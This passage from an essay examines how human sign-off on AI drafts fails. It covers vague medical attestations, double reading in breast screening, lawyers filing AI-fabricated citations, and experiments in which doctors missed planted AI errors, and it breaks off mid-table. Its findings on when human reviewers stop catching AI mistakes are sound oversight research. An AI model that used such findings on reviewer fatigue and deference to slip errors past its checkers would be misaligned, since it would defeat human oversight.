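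The observers followed the residents, so they may have missed some examinations that the attending physician did separately. Three of the original twelve residents also withdrew their data after learning the study's real purpose. But the errors followed a pattern. Among patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, only 3 of 55 documented examinations of that region were unsupported, compared with 27 of 33 documented examinations of the ears, nose and throat. The residents apparently did the examination relevant to the complaint and let preset text fill in the rest. Berdahl and colleagues note that CMS had tied payment to documentation since 1995, which gave doctors a reason to document more than they had done.

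These claims remained in the notes despite two signatures. An attending physician reading them would have seen nothing odd about a normal ear examination, and would have had to ask the resident whether it took place.

### Charts of patients the signer never saw

Emergency physicians often have to sign charts for patients whom a PA or nurse practitioner treated alone. ACEP's *Guidelines Regarding the Role of Physician Assistants and Nurse Practitioners* (2026) opposes requiring an emergency physician to sign a chart without a "real-time opportunity to be involved in the patient’s care". If a state or hospital requires the signature anyway, the chart should clearly note that the physician was not actively involved.

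ACEP also defines supervision. In direct supervision, the physician examines the patient. In indirect supervision, the physician discusses or reviews the case while care is under way. Being available without discussing the case does not count. Neither does reading the chart later, which ACEP regards as quality assurance, so the periodic chart reviews that Missouri and New York require are not supervision by ACEP's standard.

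A supervising physician's name can be weak evidence that the physician was involved in the patient's care. An article by Kusterbeck for the medical news site Clinician.com describes a study of 144 malpractice cases involving PAs or nurse practitioners, 96 of which named the supervising physician. The physician had seen the patient in five of those 96 cases and had heard about the patient in 17. The researchers could not tell in 51. Visits that lead to lawsuits are not typical, so these figures don't show how often physicians sign for patients they know nothing about. The article adds that electronic records often insert the name of the physician on duty automatically, in which case the name doesn't reflect a decision to sign.

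Melanie Heniff, an emergency physician and lawyer whom Kusterbeck interviewed, recommends this wording for charts that local rules require a physician to sign: "Chart reviewed and signed as required. I did not see the patient." This is far more useful to the next doctor than "Seen and agree", because it shows that only one clinician examined the patient. It does little for the patient already treated, though, and may look like an attempt to avoid blame. "Chart reviewed" is also vague, since it could mean anything from a careful reading to a glance at the diagnosis.

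### When physicians began reading students' notes

At Stanford Children's Health, the 2018 change seems to have led attending physicians to read more of their medical students' notes. After the hospital system let those notes serve as part of the official documentation, the share that attending physicians reviewed rose from 4% to 84%, according to the AMA. Students also said the change made their notes more meaningful.

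This probably happened because the notes had become useful. An attending physician who had to write a separate note gained nothing from opening the student's, but one who was allowed to verify the student's note had to open it to avoid writing a separate one. In a survey that the AMA cites, 48% of clinicians who taught students expected to save between 31 and 60 minutes per half-day session.

This is a before-and-after comparison at one organisation, reported by an association that campaigns against paperwork. Other changes at the hospital could have contributed, and the AMA gives no figures on how carefully physicians read or how many mistakes they corrected. Some of the increase is almost automatic, since physicians have to open a note to verify it. The increase also does not show that the records became more accurate. Before the change, the attending physician wrote the note that counted,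 and writing a note forces the author to think about each line. A physician who verifies a student's version can skim it. The same shift from writing to verifying happens when an AI scribe replaces a doctor's typing.

Still, the case is a good reason to have people sign work they need to read anyway. A cardiologist who will use the note to choose next month's dose has more reason to get it right than a supervisor clearing an inbox.

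### Lawyers' signatures and engineers' seals

Lawyers in US federal courts certify something much more definite than "reviewed". Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, any lawyer or self-represented person who signs or files a paper certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. In 2023, a judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty after two lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

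Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material fabricated by AI, typically fake citations. By 23 November 2026, it contained 2,334 cases from around the world (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people without a lawyer, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, counted 14 US cases involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by mid-October 2026.

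These lawyers had a legal duty to check and risked their licences if they didn't. Looking up whether a case exists takes moments, and Hicks's organisation, Free Law Project, offers a free tool for it. So a duty to certify doesn't guarantee even the simplest check. The database can't show how much checking the duty produces, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings lawyers checked properly, or how many fake citations courts missed. Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

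The recent decline doesn't settle the matter either. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. If he is right, fewer fakes are reaching lawyers, who may be reading no more carefully than before.

Some courts have tried narrower certificates. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a court rule change that makes filers verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Vaquill reports that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a certification rule for AI and decided against it, while the Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification requirement on a firm it had sanctioned. Anyone can test a narrow certificate, but it covers only what it names. Hicks points out that AI can also cite a real case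 for a point it doesn't make, rely on a decision that a court has since set aside, or concede an argument that the client needed. A lookup tool catches none of these errors. Spotting a misstated case requires reading it carefully, and spotting a bad concession requires a lawyer who knows the client.

A false statement in a medical note is also probably much less likely to come to light than a fake citation in a court filing, because only the filing has an opponent who gains from finding the error.

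National Law Review's *Attorney Accountability Is the Missing Layer in Legal AI* (2026) proposes that software record an explicit "attorney approved" step, showing who approved an AI draft and when. This would be no better evidence of a check than the "Seen and agree" stamp unless the software also recorded what the attorney checked and against what.

An engineer's seal certifies how the work was done. US licensing laws generally allow professional engineers to seal plans only if they were in "responsible charge" of them, which the profession's model law defines as direct control and personal supervision. The National Society of Professional Engineers says that reviewing finished drawings without having been involved in the design does not qualify. Engineers call sealing plans without responsible charge "plan stamping."

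This is a stricter condition than a final reading, and it addresses errors that a reader can't see in the finished product. An engineer who chose the loads and the method knows what the drawing should contain. But a seal, like a lawyer's signature, doesn't ensure that the signer met the condition. In 1981, two suspended walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel and killed 114 people. A change to the hanging rods had roughly doubled the load on a critical connection, and the engineering firm had put its review stamp on the drawings that showed the change. Missouri's licensing board later revoked the licences of two of the firm's engineers. One disaster can't show how often engineers seal work they haven't checked, and engineering has no equivalent of Charlotin's database.

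If hospitals applied the engineers' standard to AI, a cardiologist who held the consultation could reasonably sign the scribe's draft, because she directed the conversation and made the decisions. A supervisor who sees only the finished note could certify only a few specific checks, so the supervisor's form should list only those.

### Rewriting a vague attestation

Suppose a cardiologist signs an AI scribe's draft under the preset line "AI-generated note reviewed. Agree." Like "Seen and agree", this line has no subject. A reader can't tell whether the cardiologist compared the note with anything, or whether "agree" covers only the treatment plan or every word of the note.

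Suppose also that the draft gives the patient's dose of bisoprolol, a heart drug, as 5 mg, while the pharmacy's list has 2.5 mg. The draft states that the lungs were clear, but the cardiologist never listened to them. An honest and specific attestation might read:

> I saw this patient in person on 3 March 2026. An AI scribe drafted this note. I compared every drug and dose with the pharmacy's list and corrected bisoprolol from 5 mg to 2.5 mg. I listened to the heart but not the lungs, and deleted the draft's statement that the lungs were clear. I did not replay the recording or check the family history.

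Each statement is one that somebody else could find to be false:

| Claim | Record to test it against |
|---|---|
| Saw the patient in person on 3 March | Appointment record; the recording |
| Compared every drug and dose, and corrected one | Pharmacy's list; the draft and the signed note |
| Deleted the statement about the lungs | The draft and the signed note |
| Did not replay the recording | The audit log of who opened it |

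The attestation deliberately omits "I read the whole note" because no record could confirm it. An auditor can repeat the dose comparison, but couldn't test a signature that says only "agree". The hospital could take 20 notes with this attestation and compare the drugs with the pharmacy's list as it stood when each note was signed. If three still contain unexplained mismatches, the signers either didn't make the comparison or made it badly.

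The claims are also narrow enough to be true. Even if the pharmacy's list was out of date, it is still true that the cardiologist compared the note with it, and the next doctor can see where the dose came from. That doctor also learns from the last sentence not to rely on the family history without asking again.

A supervisor who was not at the visit would need different wording, such as "I did not see the patient or hear the recording. I compared the drugs and doses with the pharmacy's list and found no differences." This wording rightly does not certify that the scribe left nothing out.

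All of this fails if the software fills in the sentences beforehand. "I compared every drug and dose" would then be another macro, and a more misleading one than "agree" because readers would believe it. The form should start blank and make "not checked" as easy to choose as "checked". Managers shouldn't penalise honest use of "not checked", or signers will soon learn to tick everything. They can instead set a short list of compulsory checks. If a signer's time costs $200 an hour, an extra minute per note costs $3.33, which is worth paying to find a wrong dose but not to confirm the spelling of the referring doctor's name.

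## Choose the second reader and the order of reading

The cardiologist in the last example checked her note with the AI's draft in front of her. She could instead have listed the drugs and doses before opening the draft, or a colleague could have made a second list without seeing hers. Radiologists have compared arrangements like these since the late 1940s, when researchers studying mass chest X-rays for tuberculosis found that results varied more between readers than between four types of film. They recommended that at least two people interpret every film independently, as Geijer and Geijer (2018) recount in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology*.

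### How double reading works

In English breast screening, a reader opens a batch of about 40 women's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decides whether to call each woman back for further tests, known as a recall. A second reader then goes through the same batch. If neither reader wants a recall, the woman gets the all-clear. If both do, she normally comes back for tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a small group decides, a step called arbitration. German screening also uses two independent radiologists, with a consensus conference or arbitration where necessary, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

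Some programmes skip arbitration and recall every woman whom either reader finds suspicious. This misses the fewest cancers but recalls more healthy women. If two readers each wrongly recall 5% of healthy women and err independently, together they will recall almost 10%. Under a consensus rule, the two readers discuss the case until they agree, which avoids paying a third reader but may let the more senior or more confident reader decide.

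The third reader can also work blind. In a 1978 experiment that Geijer and Geijer describe, eight radiologists read the same 100 chest X-rays, and the researchers compared ways of combining their answers. The best method was to give the deciding vote to a third radiologist who didn't know what the first two had disagreed about. This cut errors by 37% and added 19% to the cost of each error-free reading.

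Sign-off on a trainee's radiology report works differently, because the consultant (a fully qualified specialist) starts with the trainee's finished report as well as the scan. The consultant changes whatever seems wrong, and that version becomes final without arbitration. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026) looked at 993 overnight CT and MRI scans at a Nottingham hospital. Consultants reviewed the trainees' reports the next morning, after doctors had used them to treat patients. The consultants disagreed with 14.5% of the reports, and 5.6% of all the reports contained a discrepancy that could have changed treatment. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* gives similar figures of 14% and 6% for 1,250 CT scans.

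Of the 56 serious discrepancies in Nottingham, 45 were findings that the trainee hadn't mentioned. So a signer who has the original material can catch omissions, which a supervisor can't detect from an AI scribe's note alone. But these figures count only what the consultants noticed, so a fracture that both the trainee and the consultant overlooked would appear in the hospital's records as agreement.

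### Low discrepancy rates

Geijer and Geijer reviewed 46 studies of double reading in ordinary diagnostic work, excluding breast screening and trainees' reports. The rate of significant discrepancies ranged from 0.4% to 22%. The lowest rate comes from 1,081 emergency head scans reread by specialists in brain imaging, and the highest from 773 cases referred to a children's hospital and reread by a specialist in children's imaging.

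Much of that range probably reflects differences in the kind of work. CT scans of injured patients had high discrepancy rates, as might be expected when each scan contains many images and the first reader is often in a hurry. Scans of the chest and abdomen had more discrepancies than scans of the head and spine. Rates were also generally high when the second reader specialised in the part of the body being scanned. Some of this may be an artefact, since the specialist usually also decided which reading was right. In some of the children's cases, though, researchers could compare the readings with a final diagnosis, and the specialist's was more accurate in 90% of those.

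A low disagreement rate is harder to interpret. If second readers disagree with 1% of reports, the first readers may have erred in 1% and the second readers caught every error, or the first readers may have erred in 10% and the second readers caught one error in ten. Geijer and Geijer cite another review, of CT studies, in which major discrepancies averaged 2.4% and were rarer when the second reader could see the first report. Letting the second reader see the first report can't make that report more accurate, so these second readers must have either missed more errors or raised fewer mistaken objections, and the discrepancy rate doesn't show which.

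Double reading also takes a lot of time. Norwegian radiologists read about a third of all examinations twice, which took an estimated 20% to 25% of working hours in the departments concerned. Geijer and Geijer suggest keeping it for selected high-risk examinations, and think it might be more efficient to send scans straight to a specialist than to have two generalists read them.

### The arithmetic of two readers

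Suppose two readers, each working alone, each miss 20% of cancers. If their misses are independent, the second reader misses 20% of the cancers the first reader missed. Together they miss 0.20 × 0.20, or 4%, counting a cancer as caught if either reader spots it.

Now suppose that the second reader can see the first reader's answer and simply adopts it half the time. Half of the first reader's misses then go through without a second look, and the second reader misses 20% of the rest. Together they miss 0.20 × (0.50 + 0.50 × 0.20), or 12%. In general, if the first reader misses a share m₁, the second misses a share m₂ when working alone, and the second defers in a share d of cases, the share that both miss is

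m₁ × [d + (1 − d) × m₂]

| Share of cases in which the second reader defers | Cancers that both miss | First reader's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 80% |
| A quarter | 8% | 60% |
| Half | 12% | 40% |
| All | 20% | None |

The hospital pays for two readers and gets two signatures in every row.

The 4% is optimistic even for readers who never see each other's answers, because both may find the same cases hard. Suppose half of all cancers are so obvious that nobody misses them, and each reader misses 40% of the rest. Each reader still misses 20% overall, but the two together miss 8%.

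Real pairs of readers do miss some of the same cancers. In a British study of breast MRI that Geijer and Geijer include, a single reader caught 80% of cancers and two readers who worked blind caught 91%. They would have caught 96% if their misses were independent. The gap is wider in the Danish screening records in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*. First readers caught 63.7% of cancers, and double reading with arbitration caught 73.9%, whereas two equally good readers with independent misses would have caught 87%. Part of this gap may come from arbitrators dismissing cancers that one reader had spotted. The count also includes cancers diagnosed up to two years later, some of which no reader could have seen on the mammogram.

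A second reader of AI work should therefore have different information or different weaknesses from the first. Two supervisors who check a scribe's note without the recording will miss the same omissions, however strictly the hospital keeps them apart. A second copy of the same AI model is also likely to repeat many of the first copy's mistakes.

### Do second readers defer?

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used records of 1.1 million women from 43 English screening centres. In 34% of cases, the software hid the first reader's decision from the second (blinding). Among women at their first screening, when the first reader wanted a recall, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader saw nothing suspicious, the second wanted a recall in 2.3% of cases either way.

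If seeing the first reader's decision caused the whole difference, second readers went along with about one in six of the recalls that they would otherwise have rejected. That is much less deference than in the example above, and it apparently didn't extend to all-clears, where deference can let cancers go undetected. Deferring to recalls brings more healthy women back for tests, because two readers who agree on a recall usually bypass arbitration. Consistent with this, 22.1% of recalled women had cancer when the second reader was blinded and 20.6% when not. The share of cancers caught was practically the same, 82.4% with blinding and 82.6% without.

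Blinding was not randomised, so the centres that used it may have had better readers. First readers, who had no earlier decision to copy, also recalled somewhat fewer women when the second reader was blinded. The effect on recalls was similar in six centres that used both methods, which is mildly reassuring.

Cooper and colleagues also summarise a Dutch study in which blinding made a much bigger difference. With blinding, the share of cancers caught rose from 75.5% to 83.1%, and false alarms rose from 2.2% to 2.6% of women. The Dutch programme recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed, so no arbitrator could dismiss a suspicion that only one reader had. The English evidence suggests that hiding the first answer reduces false alarms, and the Dutch evidence suggests that it finds more cancers. Neither suggests that it misses more cancers, and it takes little effort, so it is a sensible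 default wherever two people read the same material.

### Do second readers tire?

Psychologists have reported for over 70 years that people searching for rare targets detect fewer of them as time goes on, an effect called the vigilance decrement. This could weaken double reading if both readers take a batch in the same order, because both will be most tired when they reach the same women.

Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested an inexpensive remedy at 46 English centres. Software randomly assigned each of about 37,700 batches either to be read in the same order by both readers or to be read in reverse by one of them, so that the two readers were freshest for different women. The trial covered 1,194,147 women and 360 readers.

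Reversing the order made no difference. Readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women when the two readers used opposite orders and 0.87% when they used the same order. The trial was large enough to make a gain of more than four cancers per 10,000 women unlikely, and the team had hoped for five. Recalls and disagreements between readers hardly changed either. The second reader could often see the first one's decision, which might have hidden a benefit, but the result was the same in the 16 centres whose software prevented this.

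Both groups in the trial had two readers, so it did not test whether a second reader helps. The remedy probably failed because readers were not very tired to begin with. They were as likely to detect a cancer in the 40th woman of a batch as in the first. Over the same stretch, the share of women a single reader wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%.

A batch takes only 20 to 30 minutes, which may be too short for fatigue to show. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) therefore used the trial's data to study sessions in which readers assessed as many as 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more. They counted cancers that appeared within three years of an all-clear to estimate how many readers had missed. The share of cancers caught did not fall during a session, but recalls fell from 4.7% of women at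 the start to 3.2% at the 200th woman, and the time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55.

As the readers sped up and raised fewer alarms, they became more accurate, because the alarms they dropped were mostly false. A manager who saw only the speed and the drop in alarms might well conclude that they had stopped paying attention. Yu and colleagues had no later outcomes to judge the code reviewers who approved more over time.

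The English result may not hold everywhere. In Norwegian records of 610,104 women, which the 2024 paper also discusses, radiologists detected about 5% fewer cancers and raised 19% fewer false alarms by the 100th case than in the first ten. Those radiologists may have put difficult cases aside for later, and the Norwegian study didn't count missed cancers.

The English results also don't show that people approving AI output will stay as accurate. English readers interpret at least 5,000 cases a year, audit their results against their colleagues', and choose when to take a break. The testers whom Anthropic asked to approve an agent's commands had nothing comparable, and their catch rate fell sharply within a session. Both English papers also measured fatigue over minutes and hours, but someone who has approved good AI drafts for a year may have stopped checking them, for reasons unrelated to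 fatigue.

### The Swedish trial of AI-supported screening

The best test so far of using AI to replace some second readings was a trial in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the cancers that screening missed.

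In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, which were 7.2% of the total. Radiologists could see the score from the start. The software also marked suspicious spots on examinations scoring 8 or more, but hid the marks until the radiologist chose to display them. Radiologists were instructed to do so only at the end of the reading.

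| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, with only seven more false alarms. The share of cancers caught rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, which is unlikely to be due to chance. That share is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one.

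Interval cancers matter more to patients because screening failed to find them in time. They were 12% less common with AI, but the plausible range is from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the new method if they could rule out a 20% increase, which they narrowly did. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI-supported screening is not much worse than two radiologists on this measure, but only weak evidence that it is better. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have harmed anyone, although none of the increase was in the lowest-grade early tumours.

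This is strong evidence that an organisation can sometimes drop a second human reader safely, but it comes from a particular arrangement. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and a second read those that the software scored as riskiest. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience of screening.

The trial also can't separate the human's contribution from the software's. No group had one radiologist without AI, or two radiologists with it, so nobody knows how much the second radiologist would have added. The scores may have helped by making radiologists more suspicious of risky images and less suspicious of the rest. Hernström and colleagues intended this departure from independent reading, and call it a "beneficial bias".

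Some evidence suggests that the radiologists didn't simply obey the software. It flagged about 1% of examinations as extra-high risk. The radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. But ignoring a false alarm is a different skill from noticing a cancer that the AI has scored as low risk. The trial didn't test the second skill, which would have meant slipping known cancers with low scores into the day's work. It therefore doesn't show whether the single reader of a low-risk image was a real safeguard or mostly agreed with good software.

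This could also change with time. The AI group had 20% more cancers detected than the control group among the first 80,000 women, and 29% more in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to work with the AI and perhaps trusting it more. More trust helps as long as the software is right, but it is dangerous if an update makes the software worse and the radiologists have got used to only glancing at anything that scores 3.

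### Human first, AI first, or both independently

In a **human-first** order, the signer reaches an answer before seeing the AI's. Many approved imaging products work this way, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography*. In the radiology experiment in *Who Goes First?* (2022), participants who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. So committing first protects people from bad advice but also leads them to ignore some good advice.

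It also takes time. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a 2026 review of studies on finding lung nodules in CT scans, reports that radiologists took about 78 seconds longer per case when they looked at the AI's marks after their own reading, and about 11 seconds less when they saw the marks from the start. Neither difference was statistically significant. At $200 an hour, the extra 78 seconds cost $4.33. Reading first keeps radiologists practising the skill they need to judge the AI, and gives them a dated first opinion to show a jury if something goes wrong.

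**AI first.** The signer starts from the AI's answer. This order is normally the cheapest and is the usual one for AI scribes, drafted replies and code, but readers sometimes follow a wrong suggestion. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared radiologists who read second after an AI with those who read second after a colleague. The final decision was correct in 80.8% of cases after the AI and 85.0% after a colleague. The AI caught nearly as many cancers as the human first readers (83.6% against 84.3%), but the final catch rate was 85.2% when the AI went first and 90.7% when a human did. The second reader therefore seems to have added less after the AI.

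That comparison reflects more than reading order, because this AI raised false alarms for 28.5% of the healthy women and the human first readers for 15.5%. The mammograms also contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does. The comparison still shows that a second reader can't be relied on to correct the errors of a first reader who raises many false alarms.

**The human and the AI can read independently**, each reaching an answer without seeing the other's, while somebody else settles the disagreements. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, AI replaced one of two radiologists. The radiologists did not see the AI's results, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. A radiologist and the AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists, which was enough to show that the new pair was no worse. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*,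 a 2026 review, reports this result but warns against pooling it with the larger Swedish trial, because the two addressed different questions.

This arrangement comes closest to the favourable arithmetic, but it saves none of the first human's time and adds the work of arbitration. English readers disagree about roughly 3.5% of women, few enough for a third reader to handle. An AI that wrongly flagged 28.5% of healthy women would send more than a quarter of all cases to arbitration. Independent answers are easy to compare when they are short, such as recall or no recall, a dose, or whether to pay an insurance claim, but two complete clinical notes will differ in hundreds of harmless ways.

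An organisation can use different orders for different parts of the same document. A doctor who writes a whole note before opening the AI scribe's draft doesn't need the scribe. But she could spend a minute entering just the drugs, doses and plan before she opens it. Software would then compare her entries with the draft and show her the differences, and she would check each difference against the recording or the pharmacy's list. For the rest of the note, she could still start from the AI's draft.

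Whether that minute is worth $3.33 depends on how often she would otherwise defer to the draft. Suppose that 10,000 drafts contain 200 wrong doses, and that she would catch 80% of them if she always used her own judgement. If she defers half the time, she catches only 40%. Adding a minute to every draft costs about $33,300. If the minute stops her deferring completely, she catches 80 more errors, at $417 each. If she would have deferred only one time in six, as the English second readers did with recalls, she catches about 27 more, at $1,250 each. If catching an error saves $1,000, the minute is worth its cost in the first case but not in the second, so the hospital needs to measure how often its own signers defer before it makes the minute compulsory.

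## Test whether reviewers catch AI errors

Planting errors in drafts can show how often signers approve a wrong one. Researchers have tested doctors this way in several experiments since 2023, and the doctors often missed more errors than they caught.

### Doctors who received wrong drafts or wrong advice

In the experiment closest to everyday sign-off, Biro and colleagues (2025) recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area. Each physician saw 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained significant errors, which Medical Economics describes in *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One had a typo in a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis,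 a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that 20 physicians missed, on average, two thirds of the four errors in AI-generated drafts. Each error was missed by at least 13 of them, and only one physician fixed all four. Afterwards, 90% called the drafts trustworthy.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited each faulty draft without fixing the mistake, so edits don't prove that a physician checked the draft.

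*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2026 trial in *NEJM AI*, tested diagnosis instead. Its abstract describes 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the physicians got the suggestions as the model wrote them, while for the other half the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

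Physicians given only sound AI suggestions put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for physicians given flawed suggestions in three of their six cases. That difference understates the effect of the errors because it includes the three cases without them. If both groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the flawed cases was about 29 percentage points.

Junior clinicians did even worse when they had to spot hallucinations, which are statements an AI has made up. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) summarises a September 2026 study from *npj Digital Medicine* in which junior clinicians received medical information from GPT-4o in simulated patient encounters. They detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians detected none.

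These results fit an older experiment with images. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each. Its suggestions were right for the first ten, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

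| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Some of that gap may come from correct suggestions helping radiologists rather than wrong ones misleading them. Also, no real AI produced the suggestions, as Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from a machine.

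Reviewers might be misled by a colleague's errors in much the same way as by an AI's. Sánchez describes another experiment, in which researchers gave physicians identical wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. If that holds generally, a consultant who signs a junior doctor's report is open to the same mistake, and medicine's older co-signatures were less safe than they seemed.

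### Where reviewers did better

The most encouraging trial, *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), used the real records of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists from a pool of nine assessed each patient, one with help from AMIE, an experimental Google system, and one without. Subspecialists then graded the assessments without knowing which ones were AI-assisted. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones. They also found important content missing from 17.8% of the assisted assessments and 37.4% of the unassisted ones.

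O'Sullivan and colleagues also conclude that cardiologists most often identified AMIE's hallucinations, but their method can't establish this because nobody planted errors or counted the hallucinations independently. The only hallucinations on record are those the cardiologists reported, including clinically significant ones in 6.5% of cases. If a cardiologist believed an invented finding, it wasn't recorded as a hallucination, so the cardiologists may have caught nearly all of the hallucinations or only half.

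The trial is still good evidence that AI assistance can reduce errors overall. That can happen even if the doctor misses many of the AI's mistakes, provided that the AI prevents more mistakes than it introduces. But an organisation that relies on the doctor to stop the AI's mistakes needs to know how often the doctor catches them.

The other favourable case is speech recognition, where human review greatly reduced clinically significant errors in dictated notes. Someone who knows the work can often spot these errors easily. *For the record* gives the example of an orthodontic facemask that a patient had to wear for at least 16 hours a day. One system transcribed this as at least ten minutes, which an orthodontist would find absurd.

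Expertise explains part of the difference between good and bad results. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers gave an all-clear in 63.3% of readings without AI but only 23.3% with it, while very experienced readers did so in 63.3% either way. Each of these percentages is based on only 30 readings. The primary care physicians were also fully qualified, yet they missed two thirds of the errors in patient messages.

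Reviewers who know enough to read an image correctly can also be misled by AI when they decide on treatment. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which radiology residents received AI risk estimates that conflicted with the images. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, the residents still followed the AI to the wrong treatment plan. A test of image reading alone would have missed these errors.

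Access to the source also helps reviewers catch errors. AMIE worked from written reports, but the cardiologists could open the scans and heart tracings. When AMIE reported a heart muscle abnormality that didn't exist, a cardiologist questioned it and AMIE withdrew the claim. But reviewers also have to use that access. The physicians in the messaging experiment had the patients' messages next to the drafts, but only five of the 20 noticed that the child with ketoacidosis needed more than advice about stomach viruses.

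That error was largely an omission, and reviewers seem to find omissions especially hard to catch. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI failed to mark, the typical reader caught 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The absence of marks apparently reassured them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it tested the kind of mistake a signer most needs to catch, because the AI gives no sign of it.

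Sánchez suggests that the effort needed to check an answer explains these results. A radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, but a doctor checking a diagnosis has to redo most of the reasoning. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. The experiments differed in their tasks, errors and participants, so they can't show how much each factor contributed.

### Why errors get harder to catch as AI improves

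People miss rare things more often than common ones. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and usually study it with visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening experiment in which researchers cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%. The share of targets that people missed rose fourfold, although the targets were no harder to see. The effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

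People may miss rare targets because they get quicker at answering "nothing there" when that is nearly always their answer, and so stop searching too soon. Their attention may also drift. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and examined how often their minds wandered. As the title indicates, the researchers attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

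An AI system that makes fewer mistakes turns its mistakes into rare targets. Biro and colleagues suspect that this affected their physicians, whose vigilance may have dropped because most of the drafts were fine. Reading a note is not the same as searching a picture, so nobody knows how large the prevalence effect is for AI drafts. But its consequences for sign-off are easy to work out. Suppose that a new version of an AI system cuts the share of wrong drafts from 10% to 1%, and that the signer's catch rate halves as a result. If each caught error saves $1,000:

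| Out of 10,000 drafts | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 1,000 | 100 |
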